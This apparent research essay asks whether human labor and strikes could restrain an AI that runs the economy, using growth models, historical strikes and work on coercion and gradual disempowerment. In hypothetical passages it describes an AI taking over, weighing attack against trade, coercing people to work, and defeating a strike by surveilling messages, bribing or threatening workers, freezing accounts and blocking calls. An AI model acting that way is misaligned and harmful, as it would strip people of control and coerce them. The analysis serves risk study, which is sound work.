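The larger α is, the more each improvement in technology adds to the stock of machines. Suppose ξ is 0.5 and β is 1.5. If α is one third, the left side is 0.75 and growth fades, but if α rises to 0.7, the left side is 1.67 and growth explodes. Automating production can therefore make growth explode even when the research feedback is much too weak to do so by itself. This makes uncertainty about the strength of that feedback matter less than it did when production still needed people.

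With full substitution in production, α is one and the condition holds for any ξ above zero, however large β is. This is because machines multiply exponentially even without new technology, so research effort also grows exponentially. That growth is enough to keep technology improving, and better technology makes the machines multiply faster.

Suppose the feedback is very weak (ξ = 0.5 and β = 3) and capital doesn't wear out. If capital grows by 20% a year at first and technology by 2.5%, capital is growing by 40% a year after 20 years and by 80% after 30. In the equations, it becomes infinite after 40 years.

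Something similar may have happened before, with people instead of machines. For most of history, the population grew when output did, and more people had more ideas. Trammell and Korinek note that the economist Michael Kremer used nearly the same equations to explain why population growth sped up over a million years. This feedback ended when richer people no longer had more children. Growth in the number of machines would not end for that reason, though their owners might have reasons to stop it.

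### Limits from land, energy and minerals

Machines also need natural resources, which investment can't simply multiply. Trammell and Korinek put the resource share of income below 5%, with no clear upward trend. They consider a case in which the elasticity of substitution between resources and everything else is one, so this share stays constant.

Output growth is then technology growth plus 95% of capital growth. Since capital grows as fast as output in the long run, the remaining 5% of output growth has to come from technology:

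growth of output = growth of technology / 0.05

Steady growth is therefore 20 times the growth rate of technology, compared with 1.5 times in an economy with a capital share of one third and a fixed workforce. If technology improves by 1% a year, the economy grows by 20% a year instead of 1.5%. Growth would stop if technology stopped improving, unlike in the economy without resource limits. But if machines also do the research, growth is still hyperbolic whenever 20ξ is above β, which is very easy to meet.

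Resources impose a hard limit on output if they and capital are gross complements. Additional machines then eventually add almost nothing, and output depends on how much the economy can get out of each unit of land or energy. Resources' share of income rises toward 100%, while the shares of labor and capital fall toward zero. Even though machines do everything, growth continues only as fast as research finds ways to use resources better, and it slows if the research feedback is weak.

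Trammell and Korinek don't expect such a limit to matter in the foreseeable future. People use energy at less than a five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth, and the rare metals in electronics occur in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust. This is less reassuring at the growth rates in these models than at today's. Energy use would take about 430 years to grow 5,000-fold at 2% a year, but only 47 years at 20%. Even so, the limits would probably stop the growth only after machines had vastly outgrown the human economy.

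They also wouldn't bring back the power to strike. If electricity is the bottleneck, whoever controls the power plants has leverage, so people have it only if they control the plants.

### Wages can rise while the share disappears

The labor share can fall close to zero without workers becoming poorer. In the table above, total wages stay at 60 for 50 years while output grows almost 200-fold. Wages rise if people and machines are gross but imperfect substitutes, because plentiful machines make each worker somewhat more productive. At ρ = 0.5, with labor-augmenting technology and the workforce fixed, a 100-fold increase in output raises wages tenfold and cuts the labor share from 60% to 6%. The strike loss falls from 84% to 12%, so workers lose most of their leverage despite the higher wages.

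Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If the immigrants have the same skills as existing workers, wages stay the same once there is enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ, the two groups gain from trade and total wages rise, although some workers lose.

But owners might turn the equipment into robots. Suppose some capital consists of robots that work without people, and the rest is equipment for human workers. When robots become more productive, owners convert equipment into robots until both earn the same return. If equipment earns a third of income where people work, doubling robot productivity cuts wages by 29%. To prevent any cut, the technology that workers use would have to improve by 41% at the same time.

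Resource limits can lower wages too. In the case where resources have a constant 5% share of income and progress improves only capital, wages rise as long as the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is below 20 (ρ below 0.95). If machines are closer substitutes for workers than that, workers compete with ever more machines for the same land and energy, and their wages fall toward zero in the long run.

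Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a more definite answer for an economy in which computers can do all work and computing power, including the energy and hardware needed for physical jobs, grows without limit. He divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and its price rises without limit if it doesn't. His examples include food, energy, science, decision making, national security and policing. Supplementary work, such as hospitality, the arts and perhaps judging court cases, can stay at a fixed amount without limiting growth.

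Computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, even the kinds people are comparatively good at. If only people did one kind, it would stay the same size while the rest grew, and the economy would be badly out of balance. People may still do bottleneck work alongside computers, and some supplementary work may remain entirely human.

A worker then earns at most the value of the computing power that could replace her. If a job takes 10 units of computing and each unit can produce $5,000 of output a year, she earns up to $50,000, because a firm would use computers instead if it had to pay her more. Her wage doesn't grow with the economy. The labor share falls to zero because the amount of human work is fixed while computing power keeps growing.

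To illustrate the scale, Restrepo puts a brain at between 10^15 and 10^18 operations a second, and all computers together at about 10^21. Eight billion brains would still be thousands or millions of times more powerful than the computers. Computers would need about 19 times the power of all human brains before the labor share had to fall below 5%. If their power doubled every ten months, as the stock of Nvidia chips recently has, this would take about 14 years on the low estimate for the brain and 23 on the high one. The comparison is very rough, since the computing needed to replace a worker may be far from what the worker's brain uses. It also assumes that someone has worked out how to make computers do every job.

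In Restrepo's model, total wages end up no lower than they were before advanced AI. His proof uses a hypothetical group of workers who move to a zone without advanced AI, where they could produce their old incomes with the old methods. The new economy must therefore pay workers as a whole at least that much. This matters for the strike argument because people treated badly in the new economy could leave for the zone, but their leaving would barely reduce that economy's output. The proof also assumes that people and computing power are the only scarce inputs. If the zone has to compete with the machine economy to buy land and energy, its people could end up poorer than before, and an AI that wanted the land might not offer to sell it.

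The transition could be rough for individual workers. If computing power limits automation, wages change gradually. If the missing piece is an algorithm, a job can disappear as soon as somebody finds one. Workers whose skill is the last one missing earn a premium until then, after which their wage drops to the cost of the computers that replace them. Their power would peak just before they lost all of it, possibly without warning.

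Restrepo ends his paper by remarking on this loss of leverage. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of all people stopped working today, but that "in the AGI world, we would not be missed."

Restrepo finds no growth explosion, even when computers do all the research. With β = 2 and computing power growing by 20% a year, technology grows by a steady 10% a year and output by 30%. His result differs from Trammell and Korinek's because he fixes the growth rate of computing power in advance, so higher output can't speed it up. If owners can reinvest the additional output in computers, the explosion returns.

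### Who pays for the machines

Pension funds and household savings pay for some of the machines that replace workers, so people could in principle refuse to lend as well as refuse to work. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation stops depending on people's savings. In their draft of October 6, 2026, they define "breakaway" as the point at which the income of machines and AI systems generates enough saving to maintain them and automate further, without any saving out of wages.

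For example, suppose output is 100 and continued automation costs 20 a year. Ordinary capital earns 40, AI workers earn 20 for their owners, and human workers earn 40. Owners save 30% of their income and human workers save 10%. Owners therefore save 18, so they need some of the 4 that human workers save. If AI workers then take over more tasks, raising their income to 30 and lowering human workers' income to 30, owners save 21 and can cover the cost alone, even though output hasn't grown. Edhan and Hellman show that automation can bring breakaway closer even while it lowers output, because it moves income from workers to owners.

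At that point people still earn 30% of income and do work that nobody has automated. So the economy can stop needing workers' savings well before it stops needing workers. Conversely, a highly automated economy might still depend on workers' savings to automate the remaining work.

An economy that has reached breakaway can still be vulnerable to a strike, because the breakaway calculation assumes that people keep working. In Edhan and Hellman's production function, with ρ = 0.5 between human and AI labor, a complete strike in the second situation would reduce output from 100 to about 43. Owners who still saved 30% would have 13 to invest instead of the 20 they need. They would have to save 46% to keep automating, which very rich owners or an AI system might find easy.

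If ordinary capital earns a third of income, adding AI workers raises human workers' total wages as long as the elasticity of substitution between AI and human labor is below three.

Jobs also last longer than tasks, because a job needs a person as long as any one of its core tasks does. If each job has ten unrelated core tasks, 40% of jobs still need a person when machines can do 95% of tasks, and about 10% do when machines can do 99%. As these jobs disappear, total labor income can fall to zero even while average pay in the remaining ones rises, so high pay in those jobs would be poor evidence that people in general were still needed.

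### An economy without human customers

In the conference slides *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018) rebuts the common objection that machines can't take over the whole economy because somebody has to buy what they make. Economists normally treat people as agents who consume and machines as objects in which people invest. Korinek instead describes both as using up resources to maintain themselves and multiply, and as supplying work. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he says in the Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, "but the basic economic function is the same."

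Total output then has to equal what people use plus what machines use, and the equation holds even if people use nothing. A machine that makes solar panels and a machine that mines silicon can supply each other. An economy could therefore consist of machines that produce only for other machines, and people would have no leverage over it as customers either.

Unproductive machines take resources that could have supported people, but more productive ones make enough to support more people than could live without them. Land and energy are still limited, and how much people and machines each get depends on what they control. Machines could gain resources within the system of property rights, for instance by working better or saving more patiently, or outside it, through superior intelligence or force. Korinek points out that computer viruses already take resources without buying them. He stresses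 that machines need not be conscious for any of this to happen.

Korinek sees a danger of a Malthusian race, in which the population of machines grows until it presses against the supply of resources. According to the Darden School of Business, he worries that superintelligent machines, or people enhanced by technology, could claim so much of what is scarce that ordinary people fall below subsistence. Suppose a piece of land can either grow food for ten people or power machines that earn $1 million a year. The ten people must each pay at least $100,000 a year for their food, or the owner will rent the land to the machines. Their wages might buy plenty of machine-made goods and still not be enough to buy food.

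Korinek suggests guaranteeing people a subsistence income, reserving some property for them alone, or steering technology in another direction. Any of these could work if the market prices people out, but a guaranteed income and reserved property, like jobs reserved for people, last only while people can enforce them.

### From full automation to takeover

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, connect full automation to takeover more directly than any of these models. "P(doom)" is the usual informal name for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similar catastrophe. They break it into four probabilities:

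p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over. p₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start, and p₄ is the chance that an AI with good goals can't correct them when circumstances change. If all four are 50%, p(doom) is 19%. Lowering p₂ alone to 10% reduces p(doom) to about 4%. Growiec and Prettner know of no survey in which experts estimate the four probabilities separately, and they offer their own values only as illustrations.

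Some argue that explosive growth requires an AI takeover. Management, politics and military command are also tasks, and if people keep doing them, slow human decisions delay everything else. Competition also favors handing these tasks to AI, because a company that waits for human approval loses to one that doesn't.

This argument depends partly on what "takeover" means. Growiec and Prettner include cases in which people hand over decisions voluntarily to save time or money, as long as they can't interfere afterwards. But people can delegate decisions and keep the power to take them back. An owner who approves every order would slow an automated factory enormously, while one who sets its goals once a month and can shut it down would hardly slow it. The competition argument is stronger. Owners who can no longer follow what their machines do may keep a right to interfere that they don't know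 how to use, and a rival who gives up that right might grow slightly faster. This competition makes a takeover more likely under full automation, but full automation doesn't require one.

The outcome after the takeover depends almost entirely on assumptions about alignment, meaning whether the AI's goals fit human flourishing. In the best scenario, the AI maximizes human well-being and can correct its mistakes. Growiec and Prettner set the risk of extinction to zero, and people enjoy the full benefits of growth. In the worst, the AI maximizes something else, such as paperclips, and diverts all energy and materials to it, so people have nothing to consume and die at once. The machines can produce just as much in both scenarios, so the difference comes only from the AI's goal.

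Other scenarios fall in between. An AI might value only some of the things people need to survive, or its rapid growth might have side effects that it fails to notice. In another scenario, the AI stops working, and people can't survive because they have forgotten how to live without it and can't operate its factories.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that society should spend far more on AI safety, and might do better not to build such an AI if the risk can't be removed. Their conclusion depends less on the exact p(doom) than on how much people value extreme wealth. Even unlimited growth isn't worth a large risk of extinction if there is a ceiling on how well off anyone can feel, but it might be if there is no ceiling. The comparison assumes that the economy grows by only 1.75% a year without a takeover. If people could automate most work and stay in control, they would have a third option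 with much of the growth and less of the danger.

### What capital can do and who controls it

By year 20 in the first table, machines produce 94% of output and can make up for a complete strike in eight months. If people own and control those machines, they receive all of the income and can switch the machines off. If an AI controls the machines, people receive 6% and can't stop the AI by refusing to work. A government or a few owners could also be in control. The equation is the same in every case, because K measures only the quantity of machines.

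The ability to self-replicate also doesn't imply that a machine wants to. A machine that can build half a machine a year may build none if nobody tells it to, and an AI that can run the whole economy may have no interest in doing so. Growiec and Prettner have to add the AI's goals to their model as a separate assumption, and Korinek leaves open whether machines get their resources by trade or by force.

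Control has long mattered more than the ability to produce. *The Economics of Transformative AI* describes land as the bottleneck before the Industrial Revolution, when most people had barely enough to live on. The lords who controlled the land were the most powerful people, although the peasants did the farming and everyone depended on them for food.

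## What happened when people withheld something essential

Some rulers have lost power when the people they depended on stopped working, and others have kept it. A general strike helped defeat a coup in Germany in 1920, and striking oil workers helped bring down the Shah of Iran in 1979, but the Polish government broke a wave of strikes in about two weeks in 1981. Russia's cutoff of Germany's gas in 2022 didn't involve labor, but economists had already used an elasticity of substitution to forecast the damage, so the outcome is a rare check on the kind of arithmetic behind the strike argument.

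### Germany, 1920: a general strike against a coup

On March 13, 1920, a naval brigade marched into Berlin and the right-wing politician Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor. The elected government fled, and the trade unions called a general strike. Thousands of Berlin workers stopped work before the call reached them, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. Riddell (2021), in *1920*, says 12 million people went on strike, which would be more than a third of the German workforce. By March 15, Berlin had no traffic, electricity or gas. The unions had exempted the waterworks, but German History in Documents and Images, an online collection of historical sources, reports that the water failed too. Kapp gave up on March 17.

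Kapp failed because he couldn't govern. Officials in the ministries refused to follow his orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. The people who refused were few compared with the 12 million strikers, but he needed them just as much. Army units outside Berlin were split, and some were waiting to see who would win. The loss of lighting and trams in the capital probably helped them decide. Lost output can't have been what beat him, because even if every workplace in Germany had closed for those four days, the country would have lost only about 1% of a year's production.

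An AI system that could do the ministries' work itself would be less vulnerable to disobedient officials, though it would still need the electricity.

The strikers had less success in deciding what came next. The unions stayed on strike until March 22 to press political demands, including the resignation of the defense minister. According to German History in Documents and Images, strikes in the main industrial areas continued until troops put them down.

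### Iran, 1978–79: a small workforce at a bottleneck

The Iranian oil strikes involved far fewer people and lasted much longer. Oil workers made up 2.3% of Iran's 3.54 million workers (roughly 80,000 people), or 4.5% (roughly 160,000) if subcontractors' employees are included, according to Jafari's *The Imam, the strikers and the black, black oil*. But oil exports had earned most of the country's foreign currency for decades, and the army ran on fuel from the refineries.

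A new military government broke the Iranian oil workers' early strikes in November 1978 by arresting around 200 strike leaders, raising pay, and threatening to dismiss workers and evict them from company housing (Jafari 2018, *Oil, labour and revolution in Iran*). Most workers were back by November 19, and by December 2 output had returned to its old level of just under 6 million barrels a day.

The strike that began that day was better organized, with elected committees in many refineries and offices, and it aimed to remove the Shah. Output fell below 1 million barrels a day by the middle of the month. New threats pushed it back up to 2.2 million but also led more than 6,000 workers to quit in protest, and by December 30 output was down to 250,000. Exports had stopped on December 26, according to *The Iranian Oil Crisis* (Phillips, 1979). At the price Jafari gives, $12.50 a barrel, the lost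 production was worth about $70 million a day. The Shah left the country in January, and the monarchy fell on February 11.

The government couldn't replace the strikers. It sent navy technicians to the oil fields, but some didn't know which way the oil was supposed to flow, and at one site they did an estimated $3 million of damage. Soldiers could bring workers to their machines but had trouble making them work. On December 17, workers at the Abadan refinery turned the machines on so that the soldiers would stay away, then worked slowly or not at all.

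The strikers also had unusual financial support. Abadan's refinery workers drew their wages until late December, and merchants and clerics collected money for strikers in several places. Even so, they nearly split over whether to keep producing fuel for Iranian homes. One man told a journalist he would "kill any fellow striker" who kept heating oil from his mother. Strikers beat up colleagues who went on working, and someone burned down one man's house.

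The merchants' money gave Islamists influence over the strikes. After the government closed the bank account of the Tehran refinery's union, the union's strike committee turned to the merchants. Their aid came with an experienced Islamist activist, who joined the committee. On December 29 the exiled religious leader Ayatollah Khomeini set up his own committee to coordinate the strikes. By late January it supervised nearly the whole oil industry and issued export permits.

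The workers still ran production from day to day, as Weekly Worker's *Centrality of class independence* points out. In September 1979, a former energy adviser to the Shah's government thought that "real power" lay in the oil fields and refineries, according to MERIP (1980), a magazine on the Middle East. But the new managers clashed with the workers' councils, and by the end of 1981 Khomeini's allies had taken over the state and suppressed their rivals. The councils were eventually dissolved, even though the new government needed oil workers just as the Shah's had.

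Iran's oil workers were only one part of a revolution that also involved mass demonstrations and strikes in many other industries. Jafari knows of no other oil strikes that did so much to decide a revolution, and he considers the role of oil workers in Mexico's revolution and in Russia's in 1917 much more limited. Jafari (2014) argues in *Reasons to Revolt* that the Iranian workers knew how much they could disrupt. Yet their November strikes failed, even though they were just as essential then as in December.

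### Poland, 1981: martial law

Poland's workers were far better organized than Iran's. By 1981 the independent trade union Solidarity had nearly 10 million members in a country of about 36 million people, and in March of that year most of the workforce joined a four-hour warning strike. Solidarity was still defeated that year, which suggests that the number of people ready to stop work does not by itself decide such conflicts.

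General Wojciech Jaruzelski imposed martial law in the early hours of Sunday, December 13, when most workplaces were empty. Police detained thousands of activists, including most of the union's national leaders, and the authorities cut the telephone lines. They also put important workplaces under military discipline, which made refusing to work an offense against military orders. Workers occupied mines, shipyards and steelworks anyway, but they struggled to learn what was happening elsewhere, and the police and army could clear one site after another. At the Wujek coal mine, police shot and killed nine miners. The last big occupation, underground at the Piast mine, ended on December 28.

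Polish workers were no less essential than German workers had been in 1920. But Kapp had seized power without the support of the officials and soldiers he needed, while Jaruzelski already controlled the state, had prepared for months, and could rely on the army and police to obey. He could get the miners back to work without replacing them, by making it more dangerous to strike than to return.

He never won the workers' support, and the economy did badly for the rest of the decade. After new strikes in 1988, the government negotiated with Solidarity, which won almost every seat it was allowed to contest in the elections of June 1989. Moscow's new willingness to allow this also mattered a great deal. So the government's dependence on workers may have contributed to its defeat, but only after more than seven years. An AI that still depended on people could use that much time to end its dependence.

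### Germany, 2022: a forecast from an elasticity

In 2021, gas supplied 26.7% of Germany's primary energy, and 55% of that gas came from Russia (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023, *The Power of Substitution*). After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many politicians and industrialists warned that losing this gas would wreck the economy. On March 7, the economist Rüdiger Bachmann and eight co-authors, including Moll and Schularick, published a much milder forecast that a complete stop to Russian energy imports would reduce German output by 0.5% to 3%.

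The disagreement was largely about the elasticity of substitution between gas and everything else. The formula for a partial strike also works for gas if we replace the labor share with gas's share of income, which we'll suppose is 1%.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost if gas falls by 30% | If it falls by 55% | If it falls by 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 55% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 26% | 98% |
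| 0.5 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 4.5% |

The top row shows what the industrialists feared, that without gas the factories would stop, along with everything that depends on them. The second row allows a little substitution, which is enough to turn a catastrophe into an ordinary recession if the shortfall is 30%, but not if it is 55%. When the elasticity is this low, the outcome depends heavily on whether somebody can replace part of the missing gas.

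Russia cut off its gas to Germany in the summer of 2022. Germany bought large amounts from other countries and reduced its use by roughly a fifth. With an elasticity of 0.1, a reduction of that size would lower output by about 0.7%. GDP fell only slightly, but real wages fell more in 2022 than in any other year since 1950.

The forecasters were right that the economy wouldn't collapse, but the outcome is not a clean test of the elasticity they used. They had described a sudden stop in the spring, and Germany got several more months to fill its storage and find suppliers. The winter was also mild. In *Discussion of The Power of Substitution* (2023), the economist Tarek Hassan congratulates them but adds that such predictions assume prices still rise when something is scarce, so that people save money by using less of it. The government could have removed that incentive by shielding everyone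 from higher prices.

Moll and colleagues also conclude that substitution is easier for a whole economy than for a single firm, a point quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Substitutes Are Everywhere* (2023). A chemical plant may have no replacement for gas, but its customers can import the chemical. Striking engineers may likewise be right that their plant couldn't run without them but overestimate what the economy would lose, which would leave them with less leverage than they expect. Lee's guess that the world would need decades to restart chip production without today's chip workers may be too high for the same reason.

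Even so, the gas case is a better model for a partial strike than for a complete one, because Germany could buy gas from Norway and import liquefied gas by tanker. If all human workers stopped, an AI would have no other supplier of human work, which would put it in the right-hand column of the table. Iran's government was close to that position in December 1978, because it had very little time and nobody else who could run its oil fields.

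### Scarce labor can invite force

Workers who are hard to replace can usually demand higher pay, but their scarcity also gives the people who need them a reason to stop them from leaving. The economist Evsey Domar made this argument in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970). Where good land is free, a peasant can farm for himself and keep everything he grows. A landowner would have to pay him at least that much, which would leave no profit. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who live off other people's work cannot all exist together. In Russia, conquest made land plentiful in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and the state kept the landowners and took away the peasants' freedom to move.

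Domar acknowledged that England was a difficulty for his argument, because the Black Death made labor very scarce there in the fourteenth century and serfdom declined instead of growing stronger. In *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011), Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky built a model in which scarce labor can either strengthen or weaken coercion. An employer can offer a worker pay and also spend money on force, which makes refusing worse for her. Force therefore saves on pay, and it saves more when the employer wants more effort from her.

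Scarcity has two opposing effects on coercion. It raises the value of what each worker produces, so the employer uses more force to get more effort. It also improves what she could get elsewhere, for example in a town that needs workers. This makes her more expensive to keep, so the employer settles for less effort and uses less force. In the simplest version of the model, only the gap between the value of her output and what she could get elsewhere matters. If her output is worth 10 to the employer and she could get 4 elsewhere, the gap is 6. If scarcity raises these values to 13 and 5, the gap grows to 8 and coercion increases. If it raises them to 13 and 9, the gap shrinks to 4 and coercion decreases.

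On this account, serfs in Western Europe gained from scarcity because they had towns to escape to, while landowners in the East could close off their serfs' alternatives. In *Was Domar Right?*, Alexander Klein and Sheilagh Ogilvie tested the idea with 1757 data on more than 11,000 Bohemian villages. They found that where labor was scarcer relative to land, lords demanded more forced labor on balance. Serfdom already existed in Bohemia, so this is weak evidence about how free workers lose their freedom.

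If an AI took over everywhere, people would have nowhere else to go. Their scarcity would still make them valuable, but it would no longer improve their alternatives, so the model predicts more force. If several AI systems competed for workers, or some countries stayed independent, people would have somewhere else to go, something like the medieval towns.

When workers are coerced, the labor share also stops reflecting how much their rulers depend on them. Suppose labor is essential and would earn 60% of output in a free market, but lords leave the peasants only the 25% they need to survive. The measured labor share would be 25%, although a strike would reduce output just as much as before. A high labor share at least suggests that workers are free to bargain, but a low one could mean either that machines have replaced them or that they are being forced to do all the work.

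Force works badly when the person using it can't tell whether the work is being done properly, as the soldiers at Abadan found. This difficulty protects skilled workers more than field hands, but it might protect them less from an AI that watched every worker through a camera and knew how long each repair should take.

### Trade as a reason for peace

Valuable human work could also make an AI prefer peace. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that people and AI systems with conflicting goals are likely, by default, to attack each other. The AI expects people to shut it down or retrain it, people expect it to resist, and each side has a reason to act first. They propose giving these systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue. Both sides could then gain from trading year after year, and a war would put those gains at risk.

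Suppose an AI earns 10 a year by trading with people and discounts the future at 5% a year, so peace is worth 200 to it. An attack would win it resources worth 300 if it succeeded and leave it with nothing if it failed.

| Situation | Value of peace | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Attack has a 50% chance of success | 200 | 150 |
| Attack has an 80% chance of success | 200 | 240 |
| 50% chance, but trade earns only 5 a year | 100 | 150 |
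| 50% chance, and the winner can force people to do work worth 6 a year | 200 | 210 |

Trade prevents conflict only in the first row. In the second, the AI has become stronger, perhaps partly by using property it gained through trade. In the third, people have become less useful. Even if machines are better at everything, both sides can still gain from trade when people do the work where their disadvantage is smallest. But those gains may be tiny compared with the value of the land and energy that people use.

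The last row combines this argument with Acemoglu and Wolitzky's. If the AI could conquer people and keep them working, their usefulness would give it a reason to do so.

The proposal also depends on trust. An AI has little reason to give up a good chance of taking over in exchange for contracts that people might cancel next year, and people can't easily trust promises from an AI that keeps getting stronger. Repeated small trades could build trust while neither side can win outright. The proposal is therefore more convincing as a way to get through the period when people are still necessary than as permanent protection.

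### Organizing a strike against an AI

The Berlin strike began almost at once because everyone knew there had been a coup. Kapp had declared himself chancellor, and soldiers were in the streets. An AI would have no reason to announce a takeover, and workers who still got their orders from the same employers might reasonably disagree about whether anything unusual had happened. By the time the evidence was clear, the AI might have had months to prepare, as Jaruzelski did.

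People who agreed about the danger would still have to act together, and many would join only if enough others did. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter described how fragile such cooperation can be. Among 100 workers, the first might strike whatever the others do, the second if one other person is on strike, the third if two are, and so on. All 100 would end up on strike. But if someone paid the second worker just enough that he waited for two others, only the first would strike.

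Real groups are usually less fragile, because many people have similar thresholds and thousands may be willing to start, as they were in Berlin. An opponent would also have to know whom to pay. The Shah's secret police would have struggled to find out, but an AI that read people's messages might have a clearer idea than the organizers. It could offer one person a raise, threaten another and send a third a false report that the strike had collapsed. Poland's government had to cut off everybody's telephone, which made it obvious that something was wrong, but an AI that ran the network could block just the calls that mattered to the strike.

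Strikers would have to live without pay, and possibly without power. In Iran, merchants whom the government didn't control could carry cash to the strikers. An AI that controlled the payment system could freeze the accounts of every striker and donor. People would need stocks of food and a way to trade without computers before the strike began. Exempting hospitals and waterworks, as the German unions did, would reduce the suffering, but strikers who kept power stations running for the hospitals might also be supplying the data centers.

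Workers could use their power much more easily before an AI had any control over these systems. Sterri and Skjelbred propose acting this early in *Automation and Its Discontents*. They are responding to Goldstein, Herman Cappelen and John Hawthorne, who suggest that people could use AI accidents to win support for a ban on dangerous AI research. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that accidents of the right size will happen, because a small one looks like a technical fault that the company can fix and a very large one may come too late. They expect job losses to mobilize more people, because unions already exist in many countries and small businesses that fear ruin might join them.

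Sterri and Skjelbred's plan requires automation to hit many workers quickly and at the same time. If it comes slowly, governments can buy off one group at a time, and workers who lose their jobs may blame themselves for not learning new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that people who want a ban might have to let automation speed up at first, or even help it along. They admit this is ethically dubious. Speeding up automation could also bring authoritarian governments to power, which would make an international ban harder to agree on, and a movement that had helped destroy jobs would have trouble presenting itself as the workers' ally.

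They also consider the objection that AI could become dangerous before it had replaced enough workers to cause a backlash. They answer that AI costs so much to develop that companies have to keep selling products to satisfy their investors, so mass automation should come first. This is plausible for most products, but less reassuring for a company that uses its best system internally to do research, because investors may pay for years on the promise of future profits.

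A movement that relies on strikes has a further problem, because workers are likely to be angriest once machines have taken their jobs, when they have no work to withhold. They can still vote, protest and support other strikers. The workers whom AI development still depended on could strike, though their pay would probably be rising. Iran's oil workers went on strike despite receiving large raises, but by then much of the country was already in revolt.

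## Governments and firms that no longer need workers

People have influence over governments and companies even when nobody is on strike. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated, and a company that sells to workers has a reason to make what they want. A high labor share could protect people this way even where strikes are illegal or impossible to organize. If AI does the work instead, those reasons weaken, and institutions could stop serving people without anyone seizing power.

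### How institutions could drift away from people

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues develop this worry in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, boycotting companies and going on strike, and partly because these institutions need people in order to work. They consider the second reason more important, and easy to overlook because institutions have always needed people.

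In the United States, workers receive most of the income and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so people are on both sides of most transactions. Anyone with a wage can buy coffee, and farmers, shippers and baristas supply it because they want wages too. If AI does their jobs, most people have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what people want. Even a company that wanted to keep its workers would have to replace them, or cheaper rivals would drive it out of business. People also stop learning skills they expect machines to take over, which gives employers even more reason to use the machines.

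States need people for money, force and law. Suppose a government taxes earnings at 30% and spends $1 on training that raises a worker's earnings by $4. The government gets $1.20 back. If AI does most of the valuable work and the same training raises earnings by only $1, the government gets back 30 cents and needs some other reason to educate its citizens.

Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order, or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Automated weapons and surveillance would weaken both checks. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, cites research showing that local governments in China bought facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that it helped them prevent more. Officials and judges also soften laws when they apply them, and people might struggle even to understand laws that AI systems wrote and interpreted.

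Governments and firms could stop needing workers without any AI system planning it, unlike in a sudden takeover. Each system might do exactly what its owner asked, and each owner might have a good reason to ask. Capabilities could improve slowly, and elections could continue while officials relied on AI advice they couldn't check. The strike argument depends on an overlord who could lose income, but here workers might have nobody to negotiate with.

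In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are rich by today's standards but direct an ever smaller part of the economy. In the worse one, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them.

Governments could replace lost wages by taxing the machines and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that people would then depend entirely on a state that, like the economy, no longer needs them. Someone who lost that income could not look for another provider the way a worker who loses a job can look for another employer.

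### What happened in countries with oil

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from a source such as oil exports and little from taxing its people. *Extreme power concentration*, an online survey of research directions, predicts that many states would come to resemble rentier states as AI shrank the income tax base. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine base their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) on this comparison, arguing that powerful people and institutions would lose their reason to invest in everyone else, as some oil-rich governments have.

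The political scientist Michael Ross found support for the basic claim in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). Across 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, those that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. He suggested three reasons: low taxes and generous spending give people less cause to demand a say, oil money pays for police and soldiers, and a country can get rich from oil without the education and industrial jobs that help people organize.

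Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. Countries with oil differ from countries without it in many ways, and some had authoritarian governments long before anyone drilled there, so Haber and Menaldo followed the same countries over long periods. They found no general tendency for oil to make countries less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross reexamined the data and reported in 2014 that oil did begin to hinder democracy, but only around the end of the 1970s. They attribute the change to governments nationalizing their oil industries, because foreign companies had taken much of the profit until then. If they are right, oil hinders democracy mainly when the money reaches the rulers.

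Norway shows that a government can receive a great deal of oil money and remain democratic. It was already an established democracy when companies found large amounts of oil in its part of the North Sea in 1969. The government puts its oil revenue into a public fund, aims to spend only about 3% of the fund each year, and still taxes wages heavily. In Qatar, by contrast, citizens can't vote the ruler out, though they live well. Foreigners do most of the work there, and the government gives citizens free health care, free schooling and well-paid public jobs.

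So oil money alone doesn't determine who has power, and the institutions that exist when the money arrives seem to matter a lot. That is encouraging for today's democracies. But Norway is weak evidence about what would happen at a labor share of zero, because Norwegians still do most of the country's work and staff its ministries, courts and army. Even the rulers of Qatar need people to run the gas fields and guard the palace, and a fully automated state would need its people less than any oil state ever has.

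Oil money often goes straight to the government, while the profits from AI would go first to private companies. This difference could help people, because rulers would have to bargain with those companies. That could limit the rulers' power, though it wouldn't necessarily give any to ordinary people.

### Whether democracy depended on workers

Ben Garfinkel asks in *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021) whether democracy might depend on conditions that automation would end. Democracy was rare for most of recorded history and became common only in the last two centuries. If it spread because industrial economies made ordinary people's work and cooperation valuable, it could decline when they stopped being valuable.

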